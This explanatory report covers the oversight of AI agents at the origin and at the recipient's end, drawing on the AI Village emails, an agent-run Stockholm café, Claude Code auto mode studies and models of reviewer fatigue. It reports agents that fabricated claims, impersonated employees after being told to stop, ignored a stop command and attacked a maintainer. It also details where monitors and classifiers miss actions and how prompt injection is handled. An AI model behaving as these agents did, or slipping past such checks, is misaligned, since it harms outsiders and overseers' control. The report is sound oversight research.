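# Overseeing AI Agents at the Origin and at the Point of Impact

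## What is the difference between overseeing an agent at its origin and at the point of impact?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making purchases, rather than only producing text. It uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, in a loop: the model selects an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and selects again. Agents often act with little supervision, and some of their mistakes affect people who have nothing to do with them. To catch a bad action, the people who run the agent can check it at the origin, before it leaves, or the people and systems the action affects can check it at the point of impact, when it arrives.

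### The AI Village emails

Since April 2025, the nonprofit Sage has run AI Village, a project that gives a group of agents a computer each, a shared group chat and a goal, and lets them run for hours at a time. The goal for Christmas Day 2025 was to do random acts of kindness. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, started thanking famous programmers by email. The third on its list was Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. Pike posted the message on the social network Bluesky with a furious reply, adding that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry.

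In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence from the agent's log, which he recovered from the project's website. At 18:37 UTC the agent had Pike's email address, which it found by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub to reveal the author's email. Two minutes later it had a subject line, and by 18:42 it had a six-paragraph body. By 18:43 it had clicked Send and was looking for a fourth recipient.

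The log records many checks that the email had gone out. The agent confirmed the address in the "To" field, waited for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and verified that the count in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. The agent never raised the question of whether Pike would want the email, and no human reviewed it before it was sent.

Sage had seen something similar a month earlier. AI Village's November 2025 blog post *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists to promote a benefits eligibility checker and a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents also made up most of the addresses, so by the project's count only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

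Willison objected to Sage letting its agents send unsolicited email to real people with no human review, not to the inaccuracies, since agents will make mistakes. He thought a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, answered that the agents had not emailed many people until recently and that the team hadn't really grappled with the problem. Sage had now changed the agents' prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to tell them not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have made the change sooner, though he expected the time lost to the emails to be "pretty minimal". He defended giving the agents email accounts because Sage wants to learn how well they do real tasks, like running a merchandise shop or organizing an event, which require contact with the outside world.

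Willison at first thought a prompt was a poor remedy because Sage could switch off the accounts. He then realized that an agent with free use of a browser can register for webmail elsewhere, so some instruction is necessary either way.

By June 2026 Sage had added a human approval step. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must now file a request, stating the recipient and the content, before it contacts a person or posts on a site for humans. Staff approve the request only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. Replies to people who wrote first and messages to other AIs need no approval. Sage still relies on the agents to follow its instructions to use the request tool and not to go ahead after a refusal.

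### One email, from developer to recipient

The chain behind Pike's email starts with the *developer*, the company that builds the model or the agent product. Here that was Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, although the signature "Claude Opus 4.5" led some readers to blame it. A developer can train a model to refuse mass mailings and can suspend a customer who misuses the model, but it can see little about any one email. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company that hosts a model has in its logs: the input and output text, a time, a session and an account. The agent's subsequent actions take place on someone else's machines.

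The *deployer* comes next. This is the person or organization that starts an agent and gives it a goal and permissions. Sage could have set a narrower goal, withheld the mail accounts, or asked to see each message.

Sage also runs the software that turns the model's choices into actions. The model picks a tool from a menu, such as a click at certain screen coordinates, and Sage's server performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. A program on that server could inspect every action before the server performs it. This would have been difficult with Pike's email because the agents used Gmail through its ordinary web page. The program would have had to work out from a pair of coordinates and a screenshot that the click would send an email to a stranger. The same check would be much easier if the agent had to use a dedicated "send email" command.

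After the click, the mail services handle the message. Google, as Sage's provider, could cap how many messages an account sends. The service that handles Pike's mail could refuse the message or file it as spam. The *recipient* comes last, and is a person, organization or system that an agent's action affects but that did not start the agent. Pike could delete the email, block the sender or complain, but only after the email had taken some of his attention. His complaint did reach Sage, which changed the prompt within days.

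*Origin oversight* is any check on an agent's action by its deployer or developer, before or during the action. In *in-loop approval*, the agent pauses until a human accepts or rejects a proposed action, as Sage's agents are now supposed to do before they contact strangers. In *automated review*, software, often another model, allows or blocks each proposed action, as the imagined program on Sage's server would. A prompt instruction alone, like Sage's change in December, makes the agent less likely to attempt a bad action but does not check what it does.

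*Recipient-side defense* is any check, filter, limit or response by recipients or services acting for them, such as the company that runs Pike's mailbox. A sending cap at Google doesn't fit either definition neatly, because Google is serving the deployer, but the cap mostly protects strangers.

### What each end can see

Sage had the goal, the instructions and a running record of what its agents were doing. Anyone following that record on Christmas Day could have known that Pike's email was the third of its kind that morning and that a fourth was in preparation. Pike had only the one email, though it included the project's name and web address, which many recipients don't get. In an example from Chocron and colleagues, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent floods another company's servers with requests. That company can see the traffic, but nothing in it identifies the account behind the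 agent.

The November emails better illustrate what recipients can't check. Heifer International, a charity, had twice turned down the agents' benefits tool. One Claude model recast a polite refusal as "social proof", the other agents picked this up, and over dozens of emails it grew into the claim that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. A charity that got such an email could hardly have found out the truth without asking Heifer. Sage already had both rejections, and one agent's memory file contained both the refusal and the false claim.

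Recipients know things that no log contains, such as what they agreed to, what else they had to do that day, and how much trouble the action caused them. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* describes Pike as a known sceptic of language-model hype, and so unlikely to enjoy a letter from a language model. Binksmith acknowledged that people took the emails worse than the team would have predicted. Sage's current rule has the same difficulty, because staff must decide whether a message will be of substantial value to a recipient, who is the person best placed to judge. Sage brought in the rule because the agents overestimated this value or did not consider it. The staff's estimate is presumably better, but they are still guessing on another person's behalf.

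### Approving for oneself and approving for strangers

The difficulty mostly disappears when the person who approves an action is also the person it affects. Willison quotes the case of Summer Yue, who in February 2026 asked the personal agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the session, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. She typed "stop" from her phone, but it didn't stop, and she had to run to her computer. In-loop approval failed badly here, but Yue noticed within minutes, knew what the emails were worth to her, and had a strong reason to act quickly.

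In the same month, an agent that apparently also ran on OpenClaw proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent responded with a blog post that attacked him by name for gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's operator was anonymous and later contacted Shambaugh, but for a while nobody could tell whether that person was watching. Willison notes some doubt about how autonomous the agent was, since a human can easily prompt a bot to do this. Either way, a request for approval would have gone to the operator, whose own reputation was not at stake.

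Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, use this distinction to advise where checks belong. They recommend human or institutional attention before consequential, hard-to-reverse changes, when uncertainty is high, and wherever the action affects people other than the one who delegated it. If the action is sending a message, for example, a check after it has been sent is too late.

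The line between a user's own affairs and other people's is not always clear. An agent that edits its user's code may alter a colleague's work, and one that changes a booking may cancel another passenger's trip. Builders also write little about where they place their checks. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public papers and documents on agents and found that 40 clearly described how the agent uses tools, but only 6 clearly described where the checkpoints are, and only 1 how anyone could contest an action. Some builders may have controls that they don't publish.

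### The café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents with real money, opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge of it. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires staff, orders stock and applies for permits, while humans make the coffee. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the company told Mona to try to make a profit, be friendly, work out the operational details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

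The agent's mistakes affected several groups of people. Andon Labs paid for the 6,000 napkins and for the 120 eggs ordered for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas get messages outside working hours, but they had taken a job with the company. Suppliers had agreed to sell to a café, though perhaps not to handle ten separate orders in 48 hours or repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" that cancelled or changed an order. The police, who had agreed to nothing, received an application for outdoor seating with a sketch that the agent had generated without ever having seen the street, and they sent it back for revision.

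PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on the company's own account, adds that Mona wrote to alcohol licensing officials under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that they would answer a human faster. Staff told it to stop, but it did the same again under another colleague's name.

Willison (2026) finds the eggs amusing but objects to the effects on people who never opted in. He considers the trouble for suppliers and police much worse than Pike's unwanted email, and argues that operators should stay "in-the-loop for outbound actions that affect other people". The impersonation is probably the best evidence for his view. Someone at Andon Labs noticed and corrected it, but it happened again. A person who had to read and approve each outgoing letter could have caught the second one as a draft.

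### Why people disagree about where to check

Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for finding failures before agents operate without oversight. Having a person vet every letter would limit this testing somewhat, but a blocked draft to the licensing office reveals the impersonation just as well as a sent one. The company would mainly lose the chance to see how the officials react.

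Cost is a harder objection to answer. In November 2026, when the café was still open, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the charges for running the model matched or exceeded the takings. Paying a reviewer would make the café's finances worse.

Shi and DiFranzo themselves warn of approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* treats the human reviewer as a weakness in the system when the agent is very fast, such as one that processes thousands of data points per second. Willison's own cases are much slower. The agent spent six minutes on Pike's email once it had his address, and Mona's burst of orders took two days. These cases don't show how far his rule applies to faster agents.

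Those who would put the duty on deployers can also appeal to the long-established law of agency, the rules for people who act on another's behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that under these rules the principal (the person who sends the agent out) carries much of the risk to outsiders. If principals could keep the gains from an agent's dealings and refuse liability for the harm, outsiders would stop dealing with agents.

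Oversight at the origin doesn't help recipients if the agent's deployer doesn't check its work, so some recipients have tried to require that check in their own rules. The maintainers of webpack, an open-source tool for packaging web code, require a human in the loop for every contribution, because unreviewed model output leaves them to do the design and code review that the sender skipped. They call such submissions "extractive". They can't see whether the sender reviewed the work, so they ask contributors to disclose significant help from AI. If a submission seems to rely heavily on AI but doesn't disclose it, they may doubt that any human reviewed it.

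## How well do people review the actions they are asked to approve?

The webpack maintainers want a human in the loop, but a person can approve an agent's work without reading it. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic says the constant requests led to approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's alternative, in which a model reviews the riskier actions in the user's place.

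### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of both kinds of review. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

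Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, and the other 110 got past both. A human check behind the automated one would therefore have added very little here.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of the missed commands, but it can't explain most of them, because roughly five testers in six approved the command even when it came early. Some may not have understood it, and others may have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do harm.

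### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary work, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because if one request in a hundred is dangerous, a reviewer who reads every request and never makes a mistake will still approve 99% of them.

OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode has almost exactly that record. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where Codex can work without asking permission. An automated reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 (99%) and denying 7. The reviewer is a model, so boredom can't explain its high approval rate. An approval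 rate is informative only if we know how many of the requests should have been refused, so the planted command is better evidence.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of requests to approve individual actions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better. Some programmers also deliberately focus on the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 interview study with 17 experienced developers, describes participants who treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did and checked it instead of the code. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent follows the plan.

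Approval counts also leave out other ways of supervising, such as interrupting the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic usage study from February 2026, reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

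Users' settings are better evidence of how well they review actions than their clicks are, because people who let an agent act without asking are not reviewing those actions before they run. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share who allow any shell command at 5%, and the share who allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues noticed a similar habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with the word "python".

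Anthropic also looked for damage in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade each session from 0 to 10 for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 means something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm that was at least this severe and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

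### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to justify a change to the product. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of *false positives* (harmless actions wrongly stopped) that auto mode would have produced in the testers' sessions. The number of false positives matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

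The testers had nothing of their own to protect, so programmers whose own files are at risk presumably check more carefully. In an independent study, people with less technical knowledge did much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

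Stakes can't explain the difference, because Yan's participants had nothing at stake either. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. The session was short, with an average of 142 seconds spent on decisions, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused, so participants were regularly reminded that refusing was sometimes right. A programmer who approves shell commands all afternoon gets few such reminders. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how people review in general, though it may be a fair estimate for long runs of technical prompts that are nearly always harmless.

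Another weakness of the data on flagged sessions is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems, so those who follow this advice will use manual approval in exactly the sessions where a severe accident is possible. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode falls even if the number of accidents stays the same.

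Willison's blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) responds to a post of the same name. He accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of its defences. All of Anthropic's data come from coding, yet it announced on October 22, 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

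### When someone else bears the harm

None of these tests included an action that would seriously harm an outsider. Anthropic's severity scale runs from a scratch file to the leak of a company's entire source code, so it mostly measures harm to the deployer and would give the email to Rob Pike a very low score.

Yan's results offer slight evidence that people may overlook the burden an action puts on others. One of the seven unrequested actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants who reviewed every action approved it (88%). The other six would have spent the user's money, deleted the user's file or exposed the user's private information, and only 21% to 35% of participants approved each of those. The call was the only one that would mainly have taken up a stranger's time. It was also free and fairly sensible, so people may have approved it only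 because they found it useful. But a thank-you email to a famous programmer is also free and looks harmless to the sender, even though it takes up the recipient's time.

On balance, approvers will probably take less care when a mistake would harm strangers than when it would harm themselves. The approver gets the finished task, somebody else gets the nuisance, and the approver may never hear about it. Few people want their name on a foolish letter to a licensing office, and the prospect of legal liability also encourages care. But concerns about reputation and liability do little to restrain an anonymous operator like the one whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. Anthropic's testers, who lost nothing by clicking "approve", may be a better guide to how people review actions that affect strangers than to how programmers guard their own work.

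### Approving a command without knowing its effect

Even an attentive reviewer can't judge what the approval prompt leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from the issue pages of software projects.

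The user's review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent's actions through automatically, typically because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In one example, the user was asked to approve "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In another, a user who wanted to replace one word in a file had to approve a dense one-line script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result.

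Zhong and colleagues also found a failure by the model in 168 reports and a failure of the agent software's own safeguards in 218, so users were not the main problem. Public complaints can't show how often approval works, because hardly anyone reports an accident that a prompt prevented, but they do give an idea of the harm a bad approval can cause. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

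Zhong and colleagues propose that users review an agent's work after it is done but before it becomes final. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes to files in a staging area. The user then reviews the actual changes in one batch, rather than a series of commands that might cause them, and accepts or discards them. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes.

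Staging works for files because the computer can keep the old version, but it can't undo a sent email. YoloFS has to ask permission before an agent reads a sensitive file, such as a private key, because reading can't be undone either.

### Do agents make people worse at supervising them?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents weakens the people who are supposed to oversee them, which is a deeper problem than tedious prompts. The paper describes this effect as "oversight degrades the overseer".

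The argument is that the user must finish a task and also check that it is done safely, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can follow. Under this load, people fall back on quick judgements. They tend to accept automated suggestions even when those are wrong (automation bias), and they take fluent writing for a sign of accuracy. Over time, the agent also does the work that used to keep the user's skills sharp, so the user knows less about the task when an unusual failure calls for an expert.

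In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", that the more an automated system can do, the less practised its operator is when it fails. Later research described the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who stop operating a system and only monitor it lose track of what it is doing and so struggle to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to AI. Developers train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many of their proposals users accept. A tired reviewer is more likely to accept a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that acceptance as success, training will favour agents that produce such summaries, even if no developer intends it, and reviewers will look even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues predict this effect but don't document a case in which it has happened to an agent.

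The claim about lost skills also needs better evidence. Much of its support comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing with a chatbot, and from programmers' accounts of their own boredom. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits the part of the argument about fatigue, but it happened within a single session, which is too short for anyone to lose a professional skill.

The evidence is firmer that people overlook their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people, in which users often let their oversight slip without realizing it, and then a controlled experiment with 36 people who programmed with an agent. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people agents that an attacker had secretly turned against them, and only 8.6% noticed. A user who feels in control may therefore have no reason to ask for a better system.

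Developers would need to implement some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose. Software could make reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or require an explicit check before a consequential step. It could also request approval less often, by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it all for review. Many users would welcome that. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and 2 more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up.

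They also suggest setting limits in advance on what an agent may do without approval. Yan's experiment suggests that users may not set very useful limits. A group of 35 participants first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that reviewed every action one by one.

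Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that deployers give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, and have them practice regularly without AI. They suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did once with each of its testers. A deployer could do this regularly and give a reviewer who misses an error a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

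The most important proposal for outsiders is probably role separation, which means that the reviewer should not benefit when the agent's output is approved. Deployers who approve their own agent's messages don't meet this standard. Sage's staff also fall short of it to some extent, since they want the project's agents to get things done.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user evaluates a page that has been returned, whereas an agent's user has to authorize one step in a plan that is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. They propose automated checks only in a supporting role, for properties that need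 no human judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone much further and now let a model make most of the decisions.

### How automated review works

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been Claude Code's default on every plan since version 2.1.283, for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

According to Anthropic, auto mode allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, without checking them. It doesn't check edits to files inside the project either, because the programmer can inspect them later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning before making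 a final decision.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, which may contain a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has planted to hijack the agent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

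The second look greatly reduces false positives but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warns that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

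OpenAI's version works at the edge of the sandbox and also uses a separate model. It denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers still found ways to mislead it. Running costs are modest. Auto mode uses a few extra tokens, the units of text that companies use to price their models, and in August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for those extra tokens. An experimental reviewer built at Singapore Management University typically took 3.2 seconds per command and cost about two cents per task.

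### What automated review misses

Independent tests have found larger gaps than Anthropic did, partly because they targeted hard cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Of all state-changing actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Even among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say that their workload differs from normal use and that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After a round of attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on that kind of attack fell from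 12% to 7%.

Even when a request is specific, a person or a classifier can't always tell from the text of a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files but could also delete the source code if the project's settings define it that way.

The Singapore team built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run also destroyed a protected file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. On a broader set of 682 risky coding tasks, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%. The agent ran on a Chinese model and the classifier on one of OpenAI's, so these figures don't measure the product exactly as Anthropic ships it.

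Wu and colleagues' own reviewer, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed container and reports what the command did. A model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. When they replaced the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper, the share of hidden-tool tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Like YoloFS, Caper can't undo a sent message, so it cuts off network access during the trial run.

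People still disagree about how well auto mode resists prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that poses as a routine step in running a project's tests and then sends the user's data to an attacker.

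Reviewing one step at a time can also miss violations, because an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user had forbidden (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). If the software refers doubtful cases to a person, it still depends on human review. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven unrequested ones to the 44 participants, who approved 46% of them.

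A more basic limit for people outside the deployer's organization is that auto mode mainly checks whether the user authorized an action. Some of its default rules protect others, such as those that block changes to shared resources or to jobs the agent didn't create. But in a test for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every action it was given when the instruction came from the user's own message. Sage's Christmas goal was vague, so a strict classifier might have stopped the email to Pike because nobody had asked for it. If Sage had told the agent to email thanks to famous programmers, the same classifier would have had much less reason to block it.

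## How many actions can human reviewers handle?

Even a reviewer who never tires can check only a limited number of actions an hour. Suppose four agents each propose 100 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing all 400 actions would take one person about 3.3 hours. In one hour, that person could review 120 actions, or 30% of the total. With 40 agents, the share would fall to 3%.

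The answer depends heavily on the figure of 30 seconds per action. Participants in Yan's experiment spent about 8 seconds on each action, and at that speed one person could just keep up with four agents. But they had only a few plainly worded actions to judge, and they still missed many of the unrequested ones. Following a coding agent closely takes far longer. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that a single task for Claude produces about 12 actions and 3,200 words of text. An average adult would need more than 13 minutes to read that much.

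Long and colleagues also interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. Some had failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer. The team then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones need attention. In a test with 16 developers, the dashboard raised the rate at which they finished short coding tasks by 63%, and the peak number of agents they supervised at once rose by about one. But they did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents.

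### What happens to the queue

If the agents can do other work while their requests wait, the requests pile up. In the example above, 280 more arrive each hour than the reviewer can handle. After one hour, a new request has to wait 2 hours and 20 minutes. After an eight-hour day, the backlog is 2,240 requests, or almost 19 hours of work. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, no long queue forms, but the four agents together can take at most 120 actions an hour. A deployer who wanted agents for their speed then has a reason to turn the approvals off.

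Waits grow long well before the reviewer runs out of time, because requests arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to human review of AI output:

average wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

Load is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. The term c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). With 30-second reviews and c² = 1, a common textbook assumption, the formula gives these waits:

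| Requests per hour | Load | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 96 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| about 119 | 99% | 49.5 minutes |

Going from 90% to 95% load adds only six requests an hour but more than doubles the wait. At 100%, the queue never stabilizes. A few difficult cases also lengthen the wait considerably. If 19 requests in 20 take about 16 seconds and the other takes five minutes, the average review still takes 30 seconds, but the wait at 90% load rises from 4.5 minutes to nearly 12. The formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue is, so it fits a team that reviews for many agents better than a programmer overseeing four.

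Bartolucci and Vivo then work out how a sensible reviewer would respond. Each minute spent on one request delays everything behind it, so the busier the reviewer is, the riskier an item must look before it is worth opening. The reviewer passes more items unread and spends less time on the rest. This result comes from their model, not from observing reviewers. If it is right, skimming is partly a rational response to the workload, and telling reviewers to be more careful will achieve little unless the workload falls.

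Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that once decisions come faster than some threshold, approval becomes a ritual in which the reviewer relies on signals such as passed tests and signs without understanding the change. The records look the same whether or not the reviewer understood it. They think adding more automated tests can make this worse, because reading test results is quicker than reading code. They offer no data and don't estimate the threshold. They suggest making people responsible for whole batches or systems, since nobody can honestly answer for each decision at that speed.

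*Human approval* is also pointless if it comes too late to stop or undo the action, so *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, gives every request a deadline. In its worked example, the software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and refuses the order if nobody has answered by then. An overloaded team will lose some legitimate work this way, but approving unanswered requests would remove the check when the team is busiest.

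### A model of a tiring reviewer

The queueing formula treats the hundredth review as equal to the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. In Turan's simulation, software called a guard scores the risk of each action, then either allows the action or *escalates* it, which means sending it to a human. The reviewer's reliability, or chance of catching a dangerous action, is

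r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews already done, C is the reviewer's capacity, slope is the reliability lost with each review beyond capacity, and r_min is the minimum reliability. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 0.5 after 50 reviews and 0.2 after 65, and stays there.

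Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents. When the guard escalated all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, largely because the reviewer was at minimum reliability for the last 60. The fewest got through when the guard escalated 64% of the actions. The total was then 42%, including both those the guard allowed and those the tired reviewer missed. Doubling the reviewer's capacity to 50 raised the best escalation rate to 72%, with 22% getting through instead of 39%. In a separate calculation without fatigue, the best policy was to escalate almost everything, because Turan weighted the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

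The percentages do not show how well real teams would perform. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the simulated reviewer never recovers. Turan also deliberately chose hard actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, whereas almost everything a coding agent does in ordinary work is harmless. In the model, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

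Escalating less can be safer, but this also requires a reasonably good guard. Even at its worst, the simulated reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while actions the guard allows get no review. Escalating less therefore helps only if most of the actions removed from the queue are harmless. Real work includes plenty of harmless actions, but a guard that also removes the rare dangerous one can easily cancel the benefit.

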